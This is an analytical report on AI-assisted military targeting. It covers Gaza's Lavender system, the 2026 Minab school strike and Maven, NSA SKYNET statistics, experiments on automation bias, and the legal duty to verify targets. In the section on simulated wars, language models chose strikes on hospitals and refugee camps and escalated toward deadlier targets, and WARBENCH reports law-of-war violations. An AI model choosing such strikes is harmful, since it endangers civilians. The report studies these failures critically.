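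The film's most disputed claim is that someone approved 500 civilian deaths for one target. The IDF says it never planned, approved or carried out an attack with an expected toll anywhere near that. The Times of Israel found that only one interviewee made the claim, and that the English subtitles made his words more definite. He says in Hebrew that "there was an approval of, like, 500 for a single person", which the subtitles translate as approval "to kill 500 for one human target". The evidence for a threshold of about 20 is much stronger, because it comes from several officers and from a separate investigation that, by one account, drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews.

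### Software or orders?

A comparison with the 2014 war, before the military set up its AI-based targeting division, gives a rough idea of how much the number of targets mattered. UN data show that 20 families lost ten or more members in that war. By 11 November 2023, at least 312 families had lost that many in the new war. That is nearly 16 times as many families, although there were only 2.4 to 2.8 times as many targets. The number of such families per target was therefore roughly six times as high as in 2014.

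So the number of targets explains only a small part of the increase. The rest must come from what the military attacked, how many deaths it accepted, which bombs it used, whether it warned people, and how crowded the buildings were. Commanders controlled most of these. Tishler confirmed, for example, that wherever there was "an enemy", the air force had stopped "roof knocking", a small initial strike that warned residents to leave.

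Despite this comparison, the software may have contributed to civilian deaths by changing what the military attacked. Senior Hamas leaders go into tunnels when a war starts, and the officers said that tools such as the Gospel made it possible to find the homes of junior members instead. A rule that allows up to 20 civilian deaths per junior member has little effect if analysts can find only a few of those members.

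Suppose, with invented numbers, that software produces files on 1,000 homes. Under a limit of five civilian deaths per attack, 400 attacks go ahead and kill an average of three civilians each, or 1,200 in all. Under a limit of 20, 900 attacks go ahead and kill an average of eight, or 7,200 in all. If 10% of the identifications are wrong, correcting them would prevent about 720 of those 7,200 deaths, while returning to the lower limit would prevent 6,000. But if analysts without software could have prepared only 50 of the files, the limit of 20 would have led to 45 attacks and 360 deaths. The effect of the limit depends on the number of files, and vice versa, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the deaths.

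The bombing of family homes also predates the software. In 2014, 606 Palestinians died in attacks on their families' homes. In 2002, a one-ton bomb aimed at the Hamas commander Salah Shehade also killed his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. After a public outcry, the military used a much smaller bomb against a meeting of Hamas leaders in 2003, and they escaped. Commanders both raised and lowered the amount of harm they would accept without changing how they found targets.

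American officials who studied the campaign seem to have worried about the automation as well as the thresholds. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), Katrina Manson reports that they considered the campaign lawful but saw Israel "leaning in towards autonomous processes". The IDF rejects that description, and said on 11 September 2026 that only people select and approve its attacks.

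### Counting the dead as targets

The military's casualty estimates suggest that errors in Lavender's list cannot account for most of the harm. According to The Times of Israel, senior IDF officials estimate that two to three civilians were killed for every fighter, and consider the Gaza health authorities' total largely accurate. That would mean roughly 50,000 of the more than 73,000 dead were civilians. Many of them must have died near someone or something the military had identified correctly.

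Investigators would need to know three things to measure the error rate: who the target of each attack was, whether he was there, and what independent evidence had connected him or the building to an armed group. The IDF says it assesses the results of its attacks, including harm to civilians, and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. In Arab News' *Can an Israeli film change the debate*, Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, says militaries generally design such assessments to find out whether they hit the intended target, not how many civilians they killed.

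A later +972 investigation is more critical of the reviews. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, an openly hostile summary by Turkey's state broadcaster, reports that the military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of attacks. The IDF's figure of "hundreds" may include less formal reviews. According to the same summary, the military recorded as a terrorist anyone the software had marked who was then killed in an attack. If so, a civilian killed after Lavender marked them by mistake would be recorded as a correct identification.

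## The 2026 air campaign in Iran and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. That morning Tomahawk missiles, almost certainly American, hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building itself seems to have been the target, unlike the houses that Israeli officers using Lavender chose because of the men they expected to find there. According to US officials, military records still classed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force, years after it had become a school.

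### A thousand targets in a day

The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based mainly on interviews with unnamed officials. The US military claimed 6,000 targets in the first two weeks and more than 11,000 by the end of March, or about 344 a day over 32 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a broadly similar estimate of 300 to 500 a day. Later totals are scarcer. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, gives 13,000 for the "first weeks" and says that Pentagon press conferences stopped after early May.

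The Pentagon has not said how many analysts checked these targets. Officials have given a staffing figure only for CENTCOM's separate civilian-harm team, which shrank from ten people to one under Hegseth's cuts. The table shows how long various teams would have had for each target if everyone spent a full twelve-hour shift checking targets. For comparison, it includes the 20-person Army team that used Maven in place of the 2,000-strong cell of 2003.

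| People checking | Time per target at 344 a day | Time per target at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (CENTCOM's civilian-harm team after the cuts) | 2 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 10 (the same team before the cuts) | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 20 (the Army's Maven team) | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 (the 2003 cell) | 70 hours | 24 hours |

These averages are a poor guide to any single target. A transmitting radar needs less checking than a building with a disputed purpose, and several targets may lie within one base. Planners can also prepare fixed sites as targets long before a war. The Minab school was on the list for the first day, so in principle staff had years to check it, but the officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time to finalize targets.

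### A school inside an old base

Local people say the school building belonged to the military during the Iran–Iraq War, which ended in 1988. Satellite images from 2013 show it still inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By October 2016 a new wall separated it from the rest of the compound, and it had its own entrances. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch, play markings and rows where pupils lined up for assembly.

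The school also had a website. Stewart and Ali cited archived copies of it in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, within about a week of the strike. The site confirmed that the school stood beside a Guard compound, so the old record had the base's location nearly right but was completely wrong about this building.

According to the Bloomberg investigation, at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a computer system. That system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used in targeting, and the database kept the old classification.

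Before the war, the Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy was high on CENTCOM's list because it can threaten shipping in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. Staff entered the Minab site, still classed as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The Pentagon has not said which officer approved the attack.

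Nothing the officials described suggests that anyone studied the school's routine. American drones presumably could not circle over Minab before the war, but satellites could photograph it, and a few images taken on school mornings might have shown children in the yard. The attack was planned and the target was a fixed building, so the military had more opportunity to learn the place's pattern of life than the strike cell had in Kabul.

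### The morning of 28 February

Saturday is a working day in Iran, so the children were already at school when the bombing began elsewhere at about 9:45. Staff decided to close the school at around 11 and began calling parents, but many parents could not get there before the missiles hit at about 11:22. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) describes interviews by the news outlet Drop Site with teachers, parents and rescuers. A preschool teacher told her pupils to get under their desks after the first explosion shattered the windows. After more explosions, she led them outside and saw the main school on fire.

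Drop Site counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, and local authorities give the same figures. Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children were killed. The difference may be three children whose remains nobody has found. Iranian state media have put the total death toll at 168.

These numbers came almost entirely from Iranian officials, so early doubts about them were reasonable. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes the journalist Banafsheh Zand, who asked why a girls' school would have had dozens of boys in it. The school taught both girls and boys, on separate floors. Zand also said that the pupils were the children of Guard sailors and that the regime was using them as human shields. Even if all their fathers were sailors, the children were civilians, and UN investigators found no evidence that anyone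 was using the school for military purposes.

### What the inquiries have found

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Stewart and Ali reported in early March that military investigators thought US responsibility was likely. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. By September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. According to the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections.

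An intelligence review has also been slow, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In late November the Pentagon still had not given a cause for the strike. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require it to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not begin while officials still call the report unfinished.

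The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran published its findings first, reporting in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, the mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", citing survivors who said that missiles had struck it twice. The mission therefore rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray.

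The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the investigators could not enter Iran. In her statement, on UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), she said the report drew on 73 witnesses, satellite images, videos and experts. The report also covers the Iranian government's killing of protesters, so only some of those witnesses can have spoken about Minab.

The UN mission held the United States responsible partly because of press coverage of the preliminary American inquiry, so the UN and American findings are not fully independent. Two other reasons do not depend on the inquiry. The mission pointed out that no other party to the war has Tomahawks, and Stewart and Ali's sources said that American forces were attacking naval targets in the south while Israel concentrated on the west.

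| Claim | Source of the claim | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | UN mission and US officials | Strong, though Washington has not accepted responsibility |
| The school building was the aim point | UN mission | Fairly strong, and consistent with officials' account of the target list |
| The target record was out of date | US officials | Consistent with satellite images, but the record is secret |
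| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Bloomberg | Press report only |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the US inquiry | Their statements, with no technical records |
| Software mistook the school for a base | Some critics' inference | None |

The UN's legal conclusion is more open to dispute than its account of the strike. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The UN mission's finding was narrower. It found that US forces aimed at the building and were reckless about the risk that it was civilian, which it described as "beyond mere negligence". US forces could have aimed at the building on purpose while believing that sailors worked in it.

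Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, and the public evidence does not show what each person in the chain knew. A planner who trusted the database may only have been careless. The case is stronger against anyone who knew that many records were old and still demanded a thousand targets without leaving time to check them. It will be hard to tell carelessness from recklessness while the American report remains secret.

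Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response offered another explanation for the strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, without evidence. In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, which may well be true but does not address the UN's charge of recklessness.

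The mission reached the same legal conclusion about a strike that day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which killed more than 20 people. CENTCOM denies attacking the town, so the dispute there is still about who carried out the strike.

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, says that, according to the UN mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the strike may have been aimed at the commander, and the building's classification would have served as evidence that he might be there. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the site was chosen for its supposed link to the Guard's navy. Both accounts could be true if planners thought the commander was working at a naval headquarters. But even with fresh intelligence about him, planners would have needed to check separately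 who else was in the building.

### What Maven did and what people thought it did

Officials involved in the American inquiry blamed an overreliance on AI, among other failures. By their account, an old record went into Maven, which helped staff turn it and many others into a list of recommended targets. Preparing such lists, including judging how each target served the operation's aims, used to take staff hours. Before the Iran campaign, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Many people have taken the officials' criticism to mean that an AI system picked out the school, but the officials did not describe that.

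Judging how well a target serves an operation's aims is different from checking that its description is true. If the aim is to cripple the Guard's navy, a building labelled as a Guard facility will seem a suitable target even if the label is wrong. Software that is better at matching labels to aims will recommend such a mislabelled building more reliably.

For reasons that are unclear, some CENTCOM staff apparently expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in a target's file. If Maven was not checking for these problems, the lack of a warning was no evidence that a file was sound, because flawed files would have passed too. But staff who believed it was checking would have become more confident with every target that passed. This differs a little from automation bias, because they were trusting the software to do something it may never have been designed to do.

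Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. This may be an accurate description of its contract, but two people familiar with the contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. Palantir employees work at CENTCOM's headquarters to keep the software running, so users should have been able to ask them what Maven checked.

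Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. That suggests software can help find errors in target intelligence, and that Maven previously did less of this checking, or none. No one has published how many bad records the feature misses or how many good ones it wrongly flags.

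It is hard to say whether the military would have bombed the school without Maven. The wrong classification was in the database anyway, and a slower staff could have copied it onto a paper list. Slower work would have given more people a reason to open the file, but that would have helped only if one of them had looked at a recent photograph.

CENTCOM's civilian-harm team did not review the site either, though such reviews, while not mandatory, had become routine in recent years. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning. The officials involved in the inquiry also named the cuts among the factors behind the error. But Bloomberg's reporters wrote that it was unclear whether the usual checks, which include mapping the civilian surroundings, would have raised questions about the school. In November 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Massie forces House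 vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*, Representative Thomas Massie brought articles of impeachment that accuse Hegseth of dismantling civilian-protection safeguards and cite Minab.

### A correct coordinate with an old description

As far as anyone has shown, the missiles went where the military sent them. This type of error is specific to geographic targets. A person can move, so his pursuers have to keep track of him for his file to be useful in an attack. The coordinates are the most precise entry in a building's file and stay correct for as long as it stands, so the file can seem reliable even when other entries are wrong.

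The later steps in the targeting cycle may not expose the mistake. Weapons specialists can confirm that the missile will reach the coordinates. A lawyer who reads "Revolutionary Guard naval facility" will reasonably conclude that it is a military objective. The estimate of civilian deaths can also be too low, since planners expect fewer children in a naval office than in a school. The no-strike list could have helped only if someone had added the school to it.

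The wall built by 2016 divided one compound into two places with different users, but the old description continued to cover both. A neighbouring clinic apparently got its own wall later, between 2022 and 2023. An entry for the whole compound that was mostly right when an analyst updated it in 2017 could still have been wrong about the clinic a few years later.

Even a low rate of such changes produces many errors in a large campaign. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 0.4% of military buildings pass to civilian use each year and the average description is five years old, about 2% of descriptions will be wrong. That is 20 of the first 1,000 targets and about 220 of 11,000. Striking faster leaves less time to find these errors, although it does not make the records older.

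### What change detection would have needed

Automated change detection compares images of the same place from different dates. The wall, the entrances and the football pitch in Minab were all visible from space, so a reasonably good program could probably have detected them if it had the right pair of images. The school looked much the same in January 2025 and January 2026, so a program that compared images from those two months would have reported nothing. To find the error, it would have had to compare a recent image with one from when someone last confirmed the building's function, so the target record must include the date of that confirmation.

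The program would also flag many sites that were still military, because armed forces often build walls and pave yards. Suppose it examines the 1,000 targets in the invented example and flags 18 of the 20 that have changed use and 30% of the other 980. Fewer than 6% of its 312 flags would be correct.

The program would be useful even with so many false alarms, because people could review the 312 flagged sites in 156 hours, at half an hour each, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. CENTCOM's former civilian-harm team of ten could have reviewed the flagged sites in less than two days of twelve-hour shifts, if its members had the right training. The one person who remained would have needed 13 days on the same shifts.

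Somebody then has to act on the results of change detection. In Minab, a human analyst had already noticed the change about seven years before the strike, but the warning stayed in a separate system. A computer-generated alert in that system would have been no more useful. To make a difference, an alert would have had to reach the record that planners were using and suspend the target until someone had reviewed it.

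A simpler safeguard, which needs no image recognition, could be to program the database to exclude any building from strike lists if nobody had confirmed its function within, say, the past year. Some real bases would drop off the list until an analyst had checked them, and a commander who wanted to hit everything on the first morning would object to the delay. That delay seems acceptable when the building cannot move and the attacker chooses when the war starts.

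## Tests of software and of the people who check it

It became clear only after the missiles had hit in the Minab strike that a record was old and that staff had expected Maven to detect this. A test can reveal such weaknesses before a strike if the testers know the right answers. The few public tests relevant to choosing targets examine a program that searched phone records for couriers, people who took advice from machines, and language models that picked targets in simulated wars.

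### Fifty-five million phones

The US National Security Agency tried to find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan from the way they used their phones. In June 2012 it described this work in a set of slides, *SKYNET*, which The Intercept published in 2015. The agency had already linked a few phones to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. It wanted to find others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan, based on records of where and when people used them. The agency treated the places where a phone had been as evidence about its owner, not as targets.

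The software measured 80 features of each phone's use, such as how many mobile masts it had connected to and how many calls it received a day. Another set of slides from The Intercept lists habits that the agency considered suspicious, including taking only incoming calls, swapping SIM cards and often switching the phone off. Analysts could also search for anyone who occasionally visited the town of Akora Khattak and travelled between Peshawar and Lahore.

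The NSA got its best results with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that are each built from a random part of the data. Each tree sorts phones with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone connected to more than 30 masts in a week. A phone's score is the share of trees that class it as a courier's.

The agency tested the method on the phones of seven known couriers. It trained the software on six of them and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, then checked whether the software could find the seventh. It repeated this until each of the seven had been held back once. It assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. This was reasonable, because even if couriers used 1,000 of the 55 million phones, the sample would contain only about two of those.

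At a threshold where the software found half of the known couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The NSA then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

These rates are very low, but the population was 55 million phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist* calculated that 0.18% of that is about 99,000 phones. At 0.008%, it is 4,400. Nobody has published the number of couriers, so the table applies Bayes' rule with three invented values for it.

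| Couriers' phones among the 55 million | Flags that are right, with 0.18% false alarms | Flags that are right, with 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

At the lower false alarm rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a phone belongs to a courier by 6,250 (50% divided by 0.008%). Few single pieces of evidence are that strong, yet nine in ten flags in the middle row are still wrong.

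### What seven phones can show

All of this assumes that the software would find half of the couriers, a figure that comes from seven phones. It can't have found exactly half of seven, but if it found three, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of similar couriers it would find runs from about 10% to 82%. The false alarm rate is no more certain, because the NSA set the threshold by where the known couriers ranked, and one more courier who was easy or difficult to find could have moved that threshold a long way.

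A single phone could strongly affect another of the NSA's measures, mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each known courier's position in the ranking. Higher is better. The score was 1/9.9 before the agency added the extra training examples and 1/14 afterwards, slightly worse, although the false alarm rate had improved more than twentyfold. The software would score 1/14 if it ranked one courier second and the other six couriers thousands of places lower.

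Software that learns from a few examples can also mistake coincidences for patterns. Suppose someone picks six phones at random and compares them on 80 unrelated features. On average, all six will fall on the same side of the median on two or three of those features by luck (80 × 2 × 0.5⁶ = 2.5). Testing the software on a seventh phone, held back from training, is a good defence, since a coincidence among the first six will not help to find it. The defence is weaker if the seventh phone belonged to the same man as one of the six, or to a man on the same route, because the software had then already trained on something very like the phone it was supposed to find.

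The test also used only couriers the NSA already knew about. A courier may have escaped notice because he used his phone differently, and the test could not show how many such couriers the software would miss. The extra training examples probably made this problem worse, because the agency kept only phones whose travel patterns it found "interesting". SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* quotes an expert who considered random forests a good method but called the training data insufficient and unrepresentative.

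The NSA also ran the software on all 55 million phones. The agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 phones with the highest scores, whereas 500 random phones would on average have included fewer than one. It took this as a sign that it was "on the right track". The overlap shows that the software gave high scores to the kind of phone that analysts already suspected, but not that the analysts were right. The owners of the other 479 phones might have been undiscovered couriers or long-distance lorry drivers.

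The phone with the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a bureau chief for Al Jazeera. The NSA's slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and also lists his employer. According to Courthouse News, Zaidan denies having joined any designated terrorist group and says his work brings him into close contact with extremist leaders. If he is telling the truth, the software may have measured his behaviour accurately, because a journalist who interviews men in hiding has to travel much as their couriers do.

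SKYNET's results went to analysts, and according to one slide, a "human in the loop" was needed to evaluate and prioritise them. The slides do not show that SKYNET directly ordered any strike. Zaidan sued the US government, claiming that SKYNET had led officials to put him on a kill list. A judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because nothing in his complaint raised that possibility "above mere speculation", as Reason reports. The ruling was about what he had alleged, so it does not settle how the government used SKYNET. It is not public whether the NSA later improved or abandoned the program.

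### Cadets and strangers

How analysts respond to the software's advice affects whether they catch its mistakes. Automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, can both cause deaths. Algorithm aversion leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

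In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were also no older than about 25 and had attended university. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and people could change their answer.

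The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a picture guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These figures include the roughly half of trials in which the advice was right, so following it could not cause an error. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

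The study cannot isolate the effect of West Point's training, because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all American, and more of them than of the public sample were men or had studied science or engineering. They also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. In the practice rounds, where each question had two possible answers, the public sample got 52% right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little to lose by taking advice. But the difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

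One result hints that training may make people pay more attention to how well a system has been tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when they described it as still being tested (4.6%). Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). An officer who asks how well a system has done in tests is much more useful than one who trusts or distrusts every machine, provided that the system's developers can answer.

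Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading as evidence that distrust is a far bigger problem than overtrust. They count people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, and they seem to have included people who had agreed with the advice from the start. Each cadet saw five easier aircraft and should have received AI advice on about four in nine of them, which gives 524 trials across all cadets, close to the 516 used for the cadets' percentages. If people who already agreed were included, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept his answer would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

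### When people give in

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol as enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it was an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which they decided again and chose whether to fire a missile.

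When the robot's answer differed from theirs, people reversed their own 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, it would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some of their own judgement. They never learned which answers were correct, so they could not discover that the robot was useless, and analysts who never find out what a bomb hit are in much the same position.

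By contrast, "Black Box Warfare" reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system and showed strong aversion to the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Its abstract is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). When the system explained its recommendations, participants were less averse to them and evaluated them more thoughtfully, though less aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations are right.

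The Israeli result is hard to reconcile with +972's report that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, which Kahn and colleagues think was probably wrong. But the result and the report could both be right, because soldiers in an experiment know that researchers are watching and have no daily quota of targets to meet.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports an Australian study in which Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. For some participants, software labelled the objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes.

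People seem to rely on a machine most when they are unsure or when checking takes effort. Among Holbrook and colleagues' participants, those who reversed their answers had initially been less confident than those who kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and corrected fewer of its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An officer can compare a wing tip with a picture in seconds, but finding out who uses a farmhouse may take days.

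In most of these experiments, the system also gave bad advice far more often than a good system would. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may be the least likely to catch a bad one. Kahn and colleagues' study also did not test the other kind of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

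### Language models in simulated wars

Language models can propose actions as well as identify objects, so researchers have begun to test which targets they choose. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In every run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

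| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets per run | Dual-use targets per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The list named each target plainly, so choosing the refugee camp was not a misidentification. Strikes on civilian targets were rare, however. If every country used all three actions each turn, a run contained 252 actions, and choosing at random would have produced about 42 such strikes. Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected death toll based on three past attacks, such as 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average expected toll of the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that seems restrained when tested with a single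 question may therefore choose deadlier targets as a crisis goes on.

Drinkall warns that the set-up probably influenced the results, because half the options were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. He had no human players for comparison, and all three models are now old.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tests newer language models on 136 scenarios and scores how well their decisions comply with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, scored 31.0%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The models were also inconsistent about when to refuse. None refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although these were as violent as the others.

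*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models more directly, with 519 prompts based on the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. It reports large differences among 21 models, along with systematic failures. Such a test can rule out a model that does not know the rules, but the legal answer depends on the facts in the question. A model with a perfect score could still have approved the attack on the Minab school if the school's file listed it as a "naval facility".

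### Places with known answers

All of these tests leave out the hardest part of judging a place, which is working out what it is used for when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. SKYNET drew mainly on phone records, so it did not have to reconcile an informant's report with a photograph. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their main results because people in those rounds could not see one of the aircraft's features and so could not check the advice. Drinkall told the models which building was the hospital. NGA's claim about Maven's accuracy does not cover a building's purpose either.

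No public test appears to measure whether software can combine conflicting sources about a real place and recognise when they do not establish what the place is used for. A suitable question might include an image of lorries at a compound, an informant's claim that it stores weapons, another agency's report that repeats the same informant's claim, and a three-year-old record of a clinic there. Software that counted the informant twice and ignored the clinic record would report with high confidence that the compound stores weapons, and could be wrong. The best answer might be "unknown", with a request for a new photograph of the gate on a weekday morning.

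Accuracy alone would not show whether a program's stated confidence fits its evidence. Three programs could each label 80% of places correctly but report different levels of confidence. The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a label is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better.

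| Invented program | Confidence it reports | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 95% for every place | 0.183 |
| Honest on average | 80% for every place | 0.160 |
| Able to tell easy cases from hard ones | 95% for half the places and 65% for the rest, correct at those rates | 0.138 |

An officer with an hour to spare could use the last program to find the half of the list that contains seven-eighths of the errors. The first two programs would not help him decide where to look.

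To calculate any of these scores, testers need to know what each place really was, and records of past strikes mostly lack that information. Afghan researchers visited 21 of the buildings bombed as drug laboratories and found that 17 had been laboratories. Even if those buildings had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 95%. The Coast Guard's 212 boardings are a much larger set, but they include only boats already under suspicion, so they cannot show how many smugglers the Coast Guard overlooked or how software would have scored an ordinary fishing boat.

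Armed forces could collect better answers by recording, when they take control of a town, what every tenth building had been used for, whether or not anyone had suspected it. Testers could then give the software only the intelligence that existed before the troops arrived and compare its conclusions with what they found. The unsuspected buildings would be the most valuable, because they would show the base rate and the false positives. Some buildings would have changed use or lost their occupants during the fighting, so the answers would be imperfect. A commander would also have to spare soldiers during a war to check buildings that nobody suspected.

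## What law and policy require of human judgement

Armed forces already use targeting software without waiting for tests like these, so the checks an officer must make before acting on its recommendations matter a great deal. The main legal rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions), requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, though both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

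"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the duty is heavier for an officer with time to spare. A commander under rocket fire may have only seconds to check where the rockets are coming from. The planners who put the Minab school on their list for the first day of the war could have looked at recent photographs of it beforehand.

### Checking a recommendation

A software recommendation is a claim that someone has to verify. Suppose a program labels a farmhouse as a weapons store, with 92% confidence, because lorries call there at night and a fighter's phone has been inside. An officer can confirm that the coordinates match the farmhouse, that it is not on the no-strike list and that 92% is above the required threshold. These checks do not help establish whether the farmhouse contains weapons. To do that, the officer would have to examine the evidence about the lorries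 and the phone, or find evidence the program did not use, such as the account of an informant who has been inside.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that an officer who attacks solely on the basis of the software's output is "effectively serving as a human rubber stamp". It says the officer should instead consider all the information reasonably available, including that output. The ICRC adds that when several programs feed into one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole process.

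Software also changes what is feasible. If a program can compare every building on a target list with last week's satellite images in an hour, a commander who has the program and does not run it has probably not done everything feasible. Software that makes it easier to produce a long list of targets may therefore also increase the checking the law requires for each one. The ICRC suggests that armed forces build tools to protect civilians, for example by tracking where they are or recognising the emblems that mark protected buildings. For fighting in cities, it also recommends searching public online sources for signs of civilians. The Minab school, for example, had a website. AI could help with these searches.

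### Must a person work it out?

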